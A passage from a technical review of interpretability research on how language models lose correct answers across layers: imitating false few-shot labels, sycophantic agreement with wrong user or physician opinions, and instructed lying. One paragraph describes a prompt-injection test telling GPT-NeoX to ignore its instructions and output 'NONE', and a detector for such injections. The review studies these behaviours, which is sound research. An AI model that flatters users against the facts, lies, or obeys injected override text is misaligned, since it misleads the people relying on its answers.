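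In GPT-2 XL, which solved at most 8% of any set of problems, the highest-ranked number instead moved closer to the correct result in the middle-to-late layers and then moved away again. This resembles overthinking only in numerical distance, because a number closer to the correct result can still be wrong.

### Gaps on clean inputs, task by task

The table compares the final output with the best earlier readout, except for GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B, where the layer is fixed. A positive difference means the earlier layer did better.

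| Task and model | Final output | Earlier readout | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (ARC), Qwen2.5-7B | 92.8% | 92.8% | 0.0 |
| Images (Tiny ImageNet), VGG-16 | 58.6% | 59.3% | +0.7 |
| Text classification with correct examples, GPT-J | 65.5% | 64.0% | −1.5 |
| Images (Tiny ImageNet), Wide ResNet | 60.3% | 54.6% | −5.7 |
| Larger sums, GPT-NeoX-20B, layer 43 | 79% | near 0% | about −79 |
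| Yes/no questions (BoolQ), Llama-3.1-8B | 63.0% | 71.9% | +8.9 |

On science questions and text classification, a well-chosen late or middle layer does about as well as the final output, and any small advantage it shows could come from searching for the best layer. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) reports that, at some exit thresholds, stopping early did not significantly lower accuracy on prompts with helpful context. The final output does better than earlier layers when the late layers still have to compute the answer, as in arithmetic, or match it to a multiple-choice letter.

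BoolQ is the exception, and the problem may be with the final output's score. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Qwen2.5-3B in the same way, and it reached 83.7% on the same questions. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would score about as well as Llama-3.1-8B's final output did. If the last layers only added a constant preference for "yes", calibrated scoring would remove most of the nine-point gap.

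## False examples in the prompt: intermediate layers resist wrong labels

Halawi and colleagues found that stopping GPT-J after layer 16 barely changes its accuracy when the examples in the prompt have correct labels, but raises it considerably when the labels are wrong. The two kinds of prompt differ only in their labels, so the later layers must process wrong labels differently from correct ones.

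### Four ways to label the examples

A few-shot prompt contains several solved examples of a task, followed by a new case for the model to solve. Halawi and colleagues built such prompts from 14 text-classification datasets. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of a text, detect hate speech, decide whether two sentences mean the same, decide whether one sentence follows from another, and name a text's topic. Each prompt had up to 40 examples (20 for GPT2-XL, which can read less text), labelled in one of four ways:

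- Correct: every example has its true label.
- Permuted: the labels move round a cycle. For instance, every business article is labelled "Science" and every science article "World".
- Random: each example has a label drawn at random.
- Half correct: half the examples have true labels and half have permuted ones.

Permuted labels are all wrong, but unlike random labels, they follow a rule that stays the same within a prompt, so a careful reader could work it out.

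Halawi and colleagues ran 1,000 prompts per dataset on each of 11 models. The models were GPT2-XL, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B, an instruction-tuned version of each, four Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and Llama-2-7B. They measured calibrated accuracy, which corrects for a layer's constant bias toward some labels.

With 40 examples, permuted labels lowered the accuracy of GPT-J's final output by 28 points compared with correct labels, random labels by 15, and half-correct labels by 12. A model might lose accuracy because the wrong labels confuse it or because it imitates them. To tell these apart, Halawi and colleagues counted how often GPT-J chose the specific wrong label the permutation assigned, on tasks with more than two labels. It did so about twice as often with 40 examples as with none, which suggests imitation.

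### The critical layer

Halawi and colleagues then applied the logit lens after every layer. Accuracy tended to rise with depth when the labels were correct, while with permuted labels it was nearly the same through the early layers and then fell. To mark where the two curves separate, they define the critical layer as the first layer at which the gap between them reaches half its final size.

In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the curves separated between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. The critical layer was around layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama-2-7B, both of which have 32 layers. The critical layer hardly changes from one dataset to another, which suggests that it depends more on how the model processes examples in general than on how hard the task is.

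By this definition, about half of the damage from wrong labels has already occurred at the critical layer, so the layers that "resist" wrong labels are still partly affected by them.

### How much accuracy the late layers cost

This table gives average calibrated accuracy over the 14 datasets. The "early exit" columns show the accuracy from decoding the state after layer 16 of 28 in GPT-J, 30 of 48 in GPT2-XL and 32 of 44 in GPT-NeoX.

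| Model | Permuted labels, full model | Permuted labels, early exit | Change | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, early exit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | +10.3 | 65.5% | 64.0% | −1.5 |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | +2.7 | 54.2% | 53.7% | −0.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | +0.9 | 61.7% | 62.2% | +0.5 |

The gain under permuted labels is large in only one of the three models. Halawi and colleagues give standard errors of about 1.5 points, which would make the gains in GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX hard to distinguish from noise. But 1.5 points is roughly the standard error for 1,000 prompts from a single dataset. If the published figure is the average of the individual datasets' standard errors, the standard error of the 14-dataset average is closer to 0.4 points, and GPT2-XL's gain is probably real, though small.

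Guessing would score about 36% on average, since the datasets have between 2 and 14 labels. The full GPT-J under permuted labels is therefore close to chance, and layer 16 is about 11 points above it. But layer 16 scores 64.0% when the labels are correct, so wrong labels still lower its score by 16 points, compared with 28 at the final layer.

This remaining drop measures resistance better than the raw gain does, because a layer could outperform the final output for reasons unrelated to the wrong labels. In GPT2-XL, early exit reduces the drop caused by wrong labels from 12 points to 9. In GPT-NeoX, the drop hardly changes, from 16.5 to 16.1, so that model's late layers cause almost none of it.

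Halawi and colleagues report that exiting at the critical layer improved accuracy on most datasets in every model, even when the examples were correct. The averages in the table don't show this, but they come from layers after the critical one, and a few large losses can outweigh many small gains. If the finding holds, part of the middle layers' advantage on prompts with false examples would also appear on prompts with correct examples. Halawi and colleagues suggest that what a model learns in pretraining may fit these classification tasks imperfectly.

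### How consistent the effect is

The appendix compares early exit with the full model task by task, adding two toy tasks to the 14 datasets. Under permuted labels, early exit did better in 139 of the 176 combinations of model and task, or 79%. In four models it did better on only 11 of 16 tasks, and a fair coin would land heads at least 11 times in 16 tosses about 10% of the time. The exit layer differs from model to model, and for GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX it differs between the appendix and the main table (36 instead of 30, and 27 instead of 32). Halawi and colleagues don't describe choosing these layers on separate data, so some of the smaller advantages may come from the search over layers.

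Searching for the best layer can't explain the result for Llama-2-7B, whose layer 19 beat the full model on all 14 datasets. If each comparison were a coin toss, a given layer would win all 14 once in 16,384 attempts, and at least one of 31 independent layers would do so about 0.2% of the time. Llama-2-7B was also trained on far more text for its size than the older models, which is evidence that the effect isn't limited to undertrained models. The effect persisted in larger models and in the instruction-tuned ones.

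The effect depends on the wording of the prompt. Halawi and colleagues tested GPT-J with 15 prompt formats on SST-2, a dataset of film reviews. With wrong labels, accuracy rose and then fell through the layers in ten of the formats. Four showed no such pattern, and in the remaining one GPT-J did badly whether the labels were right or wrong.

### Heads that copy the wrong label

The late layers can only pick up the wrong labels through attention, since an MLP block processes one position at a time. Each attention block has several heads, each with its own weighting of the earlier positions. Halawi and colleagues tested the two kinds of block by removing one kind from the late layers and keeping the other. In GPT-J under permuted labels, removing the late attention heads raised accuracy from 37.4% to 47.6%, almost exactly as much as removing whole layers. Removing the late MLP blocks raised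 it only to 38.0%. In GPT2-XL, removing the heads gave higher accuracy than removing whole layers (46.1% against 44.6%), while in GPT-NeoX removing the heads lowered accuracy slightly, to 44.4%.

They then looked for the particular heads responsible. Earlier research had identified induction heads, which continue repeated text. If "A B" occurred earlier and the model now reads "A", an induction head finds the earlier "A" and raises the probability of "B". Halawi and colleagues proposed that a similar kind of head matches examples by class instead of by exact wording. They call it a false induction head and give it three defining properties:

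1. It is label-attending: it directs its attention to the labels of earlier examples.
2. It is class-sensitive: it prefers labels that follow inputs of the same true class as the new case.
3. It is label-promoting: it raises the probability of the labels it attends to.

A prefix-matching score measures the first two properties together:

PM = a(same) − a(other) / (m − 1)

Here a(same) is the share of the head's attention on labels that follow inputs of the same class as the new input, a(other) is the share on all other labels, and m is the number of classes. Suppose the task is to sort words into vegetables, sports and animals, and the new word is "beet". In the prompt, tomatoes, garlic and kale have the label "sport". A head with 60% of its attention on the labels after those vegetables and 10% on the other labels scores 0.60 − 0.10/2 = 0.55. A head with 90% of its attention split equally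 among the labels after vegetables, sports and animals scores 0.30 − 0.60/2 = 0.

On this toy task, heads in the early layers scored low, and scores rose around the critical layers. This makes sense because a head can't match "beet" with "garlic" until earlier layers have represented both as vegetables. Ordinary induction heads depend less on earlier processing. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) found them mostly in the early and middle layers of the Pythia models.

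To test whether these heads cause the imitation, Halawi and colleagues zeroed the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of its total. Across the 14 datasets, this closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels. Accuracy with correct labels fell by an average of 1.3 points. Removing five random heads barely helped and sometimes widened the gap. They had picked the heads using only the toy task, so the heads were not selected for how well removing them worked on the other datasets.

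For comparison, removing every layer after layer 16 shrinks GPT-J's average gap by 42%. Five heads therefore account for an effect of similar size, although the two percentages are averaged differently.

The effect also varied widely between datasets. Removing the five heads closed 11% of the gap on one hate-speech dataset, 15% on SICK, 55% on SST-2 and 95% on RTE. SICK and RTE both test whether one sentence follows from another. These percentages are unstable when the gap is small. For example, removing five random heads widened the gap by 218% on RTE with half-correct labels. Removing the five chosen heads also had less effect with other kinds of wrong label, closing 31% of the gap for random labels and 15% for half-correct ones.

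Halawi and colleagues checked the third property by decoding each head's output with the logit lens. On the toy task, the five heads raised the permuted label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's. For 100 random sets of five heads, the mean difference was −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41.

More than half of the gap remained, so other components must contribute. Zeroing a head may itself also cause damage, because the later layers then receive states unlike any that occurred in training. Halawi and colleagues suggest replacing a head's output with its average value instead.

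### Copying a label or learning a rule

One objection is that permuted labels simply define a new task. If every negative review in the prompt is labeled "Positive", then "Positive" is the right answer for the next negative review, and the late layers are following instructions. Halawi and colleagues answer this with the version of the task that uses "A" and "B" as labels. They argue that if the model only learned which label goes with which class, the middle layers should behave the same way with either set of labels. But the middle layers beat chance only with the meaningful labels.

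The control shows that the middle layers rely on what the word "Positive" means. The late layers could still be learning a new rule, because a model could first classify a review by the ordinary meaning of the labels and then relabel it. Ye, Jia and Ren interpret the permuted-label results this way in *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), and they study a similar two-step task in arithmetic. Their prompts contain sums such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, followed by 3 + 3 =. A model that has learned the pattern answers 7.

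In Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, logit-lens readouts for these prompts differed clearly from those for prompts with ordinary sums only after layer 25. Ye and colleagues traced the extra step to six attention heads, five of them in layer 32 or later. With 16 examples, the model gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. When they replaced the six heads' outputs with those from a prompt with ordinary sums, the model gave the ordinary answer every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect.

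The same heads helped the model shift letters in a cipher and add in base 8, tasks in which the user wants the second step. Ye and colleagues therefore warn that zeroing such heads to make a model more truthful may damage useful abilities. Whether the heads' effect on the output counts as an error or a success depends only on the experimenter's choice of reference answer.

Random labels are harder to explain as a new task because they contain no rule to learn, yet early exit also helped with them. A head that copies labels from examples of the same class would explain this, since most of the random labels it copies are wrong. Models probably copy labels wherever they find similar inputs and also apply a rule when the examples support one.

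### Replications with other decoders and models

The logit lens decodes some models poorly, so Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on BLOOM-560M and on GPT-Neo with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. They show results for SICK, which has three labels, so chance is 33%. When the examples in the prompt had wrong labels, accuracy in all three models peaked in an early layer at about 40% to 45%, only about 7 to 12 points above chance, and fell to chance by the last layer. They report that an intermediate layer was more accurate than the last layer for most models and tasks.

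*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* extends the finding to Llama-3-8B. It also covers Llama-2-7B and a version of each model trained to give usable predictions from its intermediate layers. Overthinking appeared on all eight classification tasks, seven from Halawi and colleagues' 14 datasets and one from their toy tasks. Because it also appeared in the specially trained versions, a poor fit between decoder and layer is a less likely explanation.

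The paper builds a method on this result, in which the model exits when a layer's confidence reaches a threshold. If no layer reaches it, the model discards the examples and answers from the question alone. The model never exits in the first half of the network, because early layers are often confident in a wrong answer. For some tasks, one threshold both limited the harm from wrong examples and kept most of the benefit of correct ones. For others, the two goals conflicted, so a threshold can't always replace knowing whether the examples are correct.

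*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) used a more extreme prompt, in which all eight examples have the same label. For instance, every label is "cat" and the new case describes a dog. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the logit lens favoured "dog" almost 100% of the time at layers 9 to 11, but 0% by layer 14. With balanced labels, the figure was also near 100% in the middle layers and then fell to 49%.

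Liu concludes that the model computes the correct answer and then overrides it, but a bias toward "dog" could also explain the scores. They cover only descriptions of dogs and include no calibration, so a middle layer that preferred "dog" for every input would also score 100%. Liu argues that comparing the two kinds of prompt controls for such a bias. That works for the late layers, where the scores differ between prompts, but in the middle layers a constant preference for "dog" would produce a perfect score on both. The fall to 49% on a fair prompt also suggests that the middle layers' score was inflated. Decoding descriptions of cats at the same layers would show whether those layers prefer "dog" regardless of the input.

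Liu's evidence about the cause does not depend on the logit lens. In Pythia-1B, copying the attention outputs of three layers from a balanced run into an all-"cat" run raised the probability of "dog" from 0.05 to 0.43, about its level in the balanced run. But zeroing the heads that most promoted the false label did not reduce the effect, whereas removing five heads in GPT-J did. Other heads may take over when these are missing. The effect of removing a few heads therefore varies with the model and the kind of prompt.

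Halawi and colleagues also ran a preliminary test of prompt injection, in which part of the input tells the model to abandon its task. They told GPT-NeoX to ignore its instructions and output "NONE". Stopping at layer 20 was more accurate on these prompts than running the full model. Belrose and colleagues found that the sequence of tuned-lens readouts can reveal an injection. On five of nine tasks, a detector trained only on normal prompts identified the injected ones almost perfectly. But a simpler detector, which used one middle layer's hidden state and no lens, did as well on those five tasks, so detection there didn't require decoding the layers into answers.

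### How far the result reaches

Newer models still imitate false examples. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, showed examples with flipped labels to eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight examples, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on SST-2 was 92.5% when the labels were correct. When they were flipped, its accuracy was 47.4%, and the other 52.6% of its answers followed the flipped labels. The paper's "override rate" counts answers that match both the true label and its flipped version. These always differ, so the rate would be zero for any model, and the reported rate of exactly zero does not support Krishna Kumar's conclusion that small models cannot learn flipped labels.

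False examples also mislead the strongest recent models. For *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,500 questions in subjects such as physics, history and computer science. The examples in each prompt consistently apply a false rule, and the wording hints that the rule is, for example, someone's private theory. Among answers that matched either the true rule or the false one, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the true rule 55% of the time. The other five leading models did so between 14% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) and 45% of the time. In the Qwen3 base models, removing the examples raised this rate by an average of 30 percentage points.

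These figures describe final outputs, and Li and colleagues did not decode intermediate layers. They did search the last 12 of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers for MLP neurons that the false examples activate and that favour the false answer. The strongest were in the last three layers, but this can't show that the influence begins late, because the search left out the first 24 layers. Resetting the top 50 neurons to the values they have without the examples moved the margin towards the true answer by only 0.07.

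The evidence that intermediate layers resist wrong labels comes from open models with at most 20 billion parameters, all released by 2024. Almost all of it comes from classification tasks, where the model picks from a short list of labels. None of the 14 datasets tests knowledge of the world, such as a country's capital.

Copying a false label works differently from getting a fact wrong. A false induction head can only promote labels that already appear in the prompt, which in the Canberra example are the false capitals "Istanbul" and "Rio de Janeiro". To answer "Sydney", the model has to infer that the examples each name a large city that isn't the capital, and then apply that rule to Australia. That is closer to the task Ye and colleagues studied, in which models learned to add one even when the required number appeared in none of the examples.

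## Prompts that invite a false answer: user opinions and instructions to lie

A prompt can invite a false answer more directly than false examples do, either by naming a wrong answer, as when a user writes "I believe the capital of Australia is Sydney", or by telling the model to lie. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model gives up accuracy to agree with a user. Some describe sycophancy as another case of a model computing the right answer and then overriding it, but the layer-by-layer evidence for such overriding is stronger for instructed lies than for sycophancy.

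### Seven models and a wrong opinion

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, put a user's wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", before four-option questions from MMLU. Seven open models of about 7 billion parameters chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average (range 46.6% to 95.1%). This average doesn't show how often the opinion displaced a right answer, because it includes questions that a model would have got wrong anyway. A model that ignored the opinion and guessed at random would still choose the user's option 25% of the time.

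To find out when the opinion takes effect, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to two of the models. They converted the logits z of the four options into a decision score for each option x:

DS(x) = (z(x) − min z) / (max z − min z + ε)

The minimum and maximum are over the four options, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The option with the highest logit always scores 1 and the one with the lowest scores 0, however close the two logits are. Suppose the logit of B at layer 5 is 1.01 and the other three are 1.00. B scores 1 and the others 0, although B's probability among the four options is only 25.2%. If B's logit is 11 at layer 30 and the others are still 1.00, its probability is above 99.9%, but its score remains 1.

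Averaging over many questions removes part of this distortion, because tiny leads cancel out when they fall on different options. But a tiny lead that always falls on the same kind of option still appears at full size in the average.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the right and wrong options had similar scores in layers 1 to 10, whether or not the prompt included a user's opinion. The scores separated at about layers 16 to 19, with the right option moving ahead when the prompt had no opinion and the user's option moving ahead when it did. Wang and colleagues place the shift toward the user's option near layer 19. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the shift came at layer 22 of 28.

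Wang and colleagues call this an override of learned knowledge, but they also observe that under a stated opinion the model "never establishes a strong preference" for the correct answer. The late layers therefore had no leading answer to overwrite, whereas in the false-example experiments the middle layers favoured the right label before the critical layer. The flaw in the decision score makes their observation more convincing, because the score would have magnified even a small, consistent lead for the right answer.

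Their patching experiment is less informative about where sycophancy arises. Copying a hidden state from the run without a user opinion into the run with one reduced Llama's agreement by 36%, and copying in the other direction raised it to 47%. But they copied the state at layer 32, the last layer. Only the output is computed after that, so replacing the whole state there is the same as replacing the answer. The 47% is also close to how often Llama agrees with a user in an ordinary run (46% to 49%, depending on the expertise the user claims).

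### The opinion arrives before the answer

In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) patched every layer instead of one. They used science questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly when the prompt contained no user opinion but got wrong when the user stated a wrong one. Among the four answer letters, the logit lens gave each a probability of about 25% until layer 16. After that, the probability of the correct letter rose sharply if the prompt contained no opinion, and the probability of the user's letter rose sharply if it did.

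Like the filtering of TruthfulQA's questions, this selection puts the final output at a disadvantage, because it scores 0% on the selected questions when the prompt includes a user's opinion. Random guessing would score 25%, so an intermediate layer's advantage is meaningful only if the layer scores above that.

For each layer, Chen and colleagues copied the state at the last position from the run without an opinion into the run with one. They measured how far this restored the original answer:

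recovery = (Δ patched − Δ opinion) / (Δ plain − Δ opinion)

Here Δ is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the user's answer, measured in the patched run, the run with the user's opinion, and the plain run. A recovery of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the original margin.

To learn when the model normally finds its answer, they also used a control prompt with no opinion, in which the correct option and a wrong one had exchanged letters. The model's letter changes here too, but only because the correct answer has a different letter. Patching into the control had almost no effect before layer 17, where the effect jumped. Patching into the run with an opinion began to restore the original answer at about layer 12. Information that pushes the model towards the user's answer therefore reaches the last position about five layers before any answer does.

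Chen and colleagues traced this information to a small set of early attention heads. Probes could easily decode the user's answer from these heads' outputs, but not the correct one. The heads that retrieve the answer, from layer 17 on, encoded the correct answer when the prompt contained no opinion, but encoded the user's answer when it did. Disabling a few of the early heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely reduced accuracy on ordinary questions. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, more heads were involved.

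The early heads respond to the suggested answer itself, not just its letter. On TriviaQA, whose questions have no answer options, eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same as on the science questions. The user's opinion therefore seems to influence the model's search for an answer, so that the right one never reaches the position where the reply begins.

### Hints that come after the question

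Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, used questions from medical licensing exams and put the wrong suggestion after the question and its options. They attributed the suggestion to a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. The physician's suggestion lowered accuracy the most, to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B. Suggestions from lower ranks reduced accuracy progressively less.

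Wang and colleagues found that a user's claimed expertise changed agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points. Joswin and colleagues attribute the difference between this result and their own to their use of recognised medical titles on medical questions, whereas Wang and colleagues used general descriptions of competence.

Using the logit lens, they looked for the first layer from which the hinted letter's probability stays at least 0.05 above the correct letter's. This crossover came at layer 17 of 32 in Llama, layer 28 of 42 in Gemma and layer 29 of 36 in Qwen. The correct letter need not have been ahead before the crossover, because both letters can have almost no probability until the hinted one rises. In Llama, an earlier lead is unlikely, because layer 17 is also where Chen and colleagues first saw any answer appear. The curves cover only questions on which the hint changed the model's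 answer, so the hinted letter had to be ahead by the final layer.

Joswin and colleagues use a second experiment to argue that the hint erases the correct answer. They trained probes to predict the correct letter from hidden states on prompts without a hint, then applied them to hidden states on prompts with one. On the questions where the physician's hint changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% after layer 28. If the probes did score above 90% on the hinted prompts before that layer, this is the best evidence from the sycophancy experiments that a right answer forms and then disappears.

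However, the probes may have learned to detect the letter Gemma is about to give rather than the correct one. Gemma answers all these questions correctly without a hint, so the two letters are always the same in the unhinted runs. Such a probe would produce the same scores, including the fall to 5%, which is far below the 25% expected from guessing.

"Erased" is also too strong because the hint comes after the question and its options. It can't change the hidden states at those earlier positions, so anything the model worked out there is still available. Wong and colleagues found a model's choice at the line break after the last option, and a correct choice may well remain there while the last position reflects the hint.

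In another test, Joswin and colleagues subtracted the unhinted state from the hinted one at the crossover layer and added the difference to the unhinted state. The sum is the hinted state, which makes this activation patching. It changed 63% to 82% of the answers to the hinted one. Adding the average difference over all questions changed at most 7% of answers. So by the crossover layer, the last position mostly holds a particular wrong answer, not a general tendency to defer to physicians.

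### Does the model register the error?

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that sycophantic models detect the user's mistake. The prompts state an answer to a trivia question and ask "Am I correct?" In twelve open models, many of the attention heads that respond most strongly to a wrong opinion also respond most strongly to a false statement with no user involved. When Pandey silenced the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging isolated statements hardly changed (from 69% to 70%).

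This shows that the heads help Gemma disagree. It is weaker evidence about the trials in which Gemma agrees, because those were a minority and Pandey ranked the heads on all trials together. Qwen3-8B is a better test, since it agreed with every wrong opinion in the held-out set. A probe trained on its hidden states to separate wrong opinions from right ones also separated false statements from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.85. A model's hidden states can therefore contain information that a probe can use to detect the error even when the model agrees with it, although the probe's success doesn't show that the model uses that information.

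Pandey also used the logit lens to compare three models of different sizes. At each layer, the measure is a gap between two groups of trials:

gap = mean log-odds when the model disagreed with the user − mean log-odds when it agreed

The log-odds compare the two possible replies, and higher values favour the correct one. The peak excess is the percentage by which the largest gap exceeds the gap at the last layer.

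| Model | Largest gap | Gap at the last layer | Peak excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20.12 (layer 19 of 26) | 8.87 | 127% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.60 (layer 30 of 32) | 3.49 | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.86 (layer 80 of 80) | 1.86 | 0% |

Pandey concludes that small models detect the error in the middle layers and override it later, and that this separate override step disappears in large models. But the gap doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose that at layer 19 the log-odds average +15 when Gemma will disagree and −5 when it will agree, a gap of 20. If they shrink to +6 and −3 by the last layer, the gap falls to 9, although neither average has changed sign. In the trials that end in agreement, the average favours the wrong reply at both layers. An override would require the log-odds in those trials to start above zero and end below it, which the gap alone can't show. The two groups probably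 also differ in their questions, since a model is more likely to disagree when it knows the subject.

The trend with size is also uncertain because each of the three models comes from a different family, so the decline from 127% to 0% could reflect differences in architecture or training. Pandey's other experiments include Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and measuring the gap in all three would help separate the effect of size from that of family.

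### Sycophancy with written reasoning

The experiments so far decode the model's state just before a direct answer. Many models now write out their reasoning first, so they do more computation between reading the opinion and answering. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ways of answering. The table shows how often models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one that the prompt attributed to a Stanford professor, on factual and mathematical questions.

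| Model | Direct answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Reasoning reduced this kind of sycophancy in five of the six models tested and increased it in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Not all of this reduction reflects better accuracy. When given a professor's suggestion, Llama switched to an answer that was neither its original nor the professor's in 37% of cases after reasoning, compared with 5% when it answered directly.

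Feng and colleagues then trained a tuned lens for each of the three open models. At every layer, they subtracted the logit of the suggested answer from that of the model's answer to a neutral prompt, right or wrong. On neutral prompts, the difference stayed near zero through the early and middle layers and then rose steeply. With a suggestion in the prompt, the difference at the last layer favoured the suggested answer before the model had written anything. They do not describe an earlier stage at which the model's own answer had the higher logit before the suggested answer passed it.

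A tuned lens should, if anything, be biased towards the usual answer on unusual prompts. It still showed no such stage, which supports what Wang and colleagues saw with the logit lens.

Telling the model to think step by step moved the readout away from the suggestion, again before the model had written a word. Feng and colleagues then cut each piece of reasoning at ten points and decoded the answer the model would have given at each. The readout moved gradually towards the model's own answer when reasoning corrected a sycophantic answer, and the other way when reasoning introduced sycophancy. They had sorted the cases by the direct answer and the final one, so the direction of these changes is expected, but the curves show that the change happens during the reasoning. An intermediate readout taken before a model starts to reason therefore shows only the answer it begins with.

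A model's written reasoning can also show where it loses a right answer. In an example from Joswin and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B considers a patient with untreated diabetes. With or without a physician's hint, it correctly reasons that the patient's urine should contain little bicarbonate. When given the hint, however, it picks the physician's option, which lists raised bicarbonate. The model had worked out the relevant fact and went wrong only when it matched its reasoning to an option.

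### Instructions to lie

In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) asked the 80-layer Llama-2-70b-chat whether simple statements were true or false. Its accuracy could exceed 95% with a system prompt telling it to be honest, but was often below 5% with the most effective instructions to lie. A model that ignored the statements would score about 50%, so a model that scores near zero must first distinguish true statements from false ones.

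They trained probes on the outputs of individual attention heads in honest runs and applied them to lying runs. Up to about layer 23, many probes also worked when the model was lying, some with 90% accuracy. In later layers, many had accuracy as low as 10%, which means the pattern that had marked true statements now marked false ones.

Patching pointed to the same depth. When Campbell and colleagues copied the attention outputs of layers 19 to 23 from honest runs into lying runs, accuracy rose from 2% to 63%. Copying the outputs of only 46 heads from these layers raised it to 83% on one set of scientific statements. They copied these outputs at the last 25 positions of the prompt. Copying them at the last position alone gave only 9% accuracy, so most of the change from truth to lie had happened at positions before the one that a logit lens normally decodes.

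A logit lens would probably have missed the truth at these layers anyway. Campbell and colleagues measured how much each layer's attention output directly changes the logits of "True" and "False". Layers before 40 contributed almost nothing, and layers 45 to 75 accounted for most of the effect. At layer 20, then, the hidden state distinguishes true statements from false ones but doesn't yet make either word more likely. Decoding an answer there would give an accuracy near 50%, which is far better than the lying model's 2% but no better than guessing.

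Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found a similar sequence in a newer, smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in *Representations in Motion*. At each layer, they subtracted the model's average hidden state on false statements from its average on true ones to get a truth direction. They did this separately for honest and lying runs. The two directions were nearly parallel in the early-to-middle layers, then diverged until they were almost opposite. Individual honest and lying runs began to separate at around layer 9 of 32, which is proportionally about as deep as layer 23 of 80.

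Any model that follows the instruction to lie should show the late reversal, because the state near the output mainly encodes the word the model is about to produce, and a model told to lie says "True" about false statements. The earlier agreement between the directions is more informative, because it means that the lying model first represented truth in the same way as the honest one.

The same sequence occurs without deception. When Yang and colleagues asked the model whether an object was to the left or right from another person's viewpoint, it first represented the ordinary left and right, and then reversed them. The model seems to apply a requested change to a fact it has already represented, much like the models that learned to add one to a sum. Yang and colleagues also looked at questions that the model repeatedly got wrong without any instruction to lie. On those questions, true and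 false statements were less clearly separated, and the turn did not appear.

A probe trained and tested only on lying runs can't establish this order. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports that probes could predict the model's "True" or "False" answer in advance, with or without an instruction to deceive. Accuracy peaked near layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B. The paper presents this as a sign that the factual signal survives. But when a model lies consistently, its answer is always the reverse of the truth, so a probe that predicts one also predicts the other. To find out which one the probe detects, a researcher has to train it on honest runs and test it on lying ones, as Campbell and colleagues did, or compare the directions learned from each.

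Intermediate-layer readouts show less of the truth when a model lies in response to an open question. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) applied the logit lens to a Llama model that had to invent a false answer. At the formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply, the late layers showed candidate lies, including "Sydney" and "Perth". The last layer at those positions predicted the next formatting token instead, and the model went on to answer "Melbourne". The late-layer readouts differed from the output, but they were no more truthful. Candidate answers also appeared at these tokens when the model told the truth, so this is a general way of preparing an answer.

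### Judging a statement and finding an answer

The results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because the tasks differ. Campbell, Yang and Pandey all gave the model a finished claim to judge. The claim's wording may be enough for the model to register whether the claim is true, even when the task doesn't require a correct judgement. For example, Yang and colleagues told the model always to agree with the user, who was always wrong. The model could have simply copied the user's "True" or "False", yet its direction for truth was still parallel to the one under honest instructions in earlier layers and reversed in later layers.

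Wang, Chen and Feng gave the model a question and an incorrect suggested answer. The suggestion interfered with the model's search for the right answer. In these experiments, the right answer never ranked first at the position where the reply begins.

Differences in method may partly explain the contrast. The evidence that the truth is present in earlier layers comes mostly from probes and directions, which can detect information that isn't yet in the form of an answer. The evidence against this comes mostly from lenses, though Chen and colleagues' patching supports the same conclusion. Pandey found that 25% to 74% of the most important heads for sycophancy, depending on the model, were also among the most important for instructed lying, so the two behaviours are not wholly separate. Training a truth probe on honest runs and applying it at every position of Chen and colleagues' prompts would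 show whether the right answer forms somewhere other than the last position.

A true answer can also form and then be lost in a conversation where the model has already given it. Chen and colleagues studied conversations in which the model answers correctly and the user replies only "Are you sure?" The question names no alternative answer, so the early heads that carry a user's opinion have no opinion to pass on. Instead, a different set of heads suppresses the model's first answer and promotes another.

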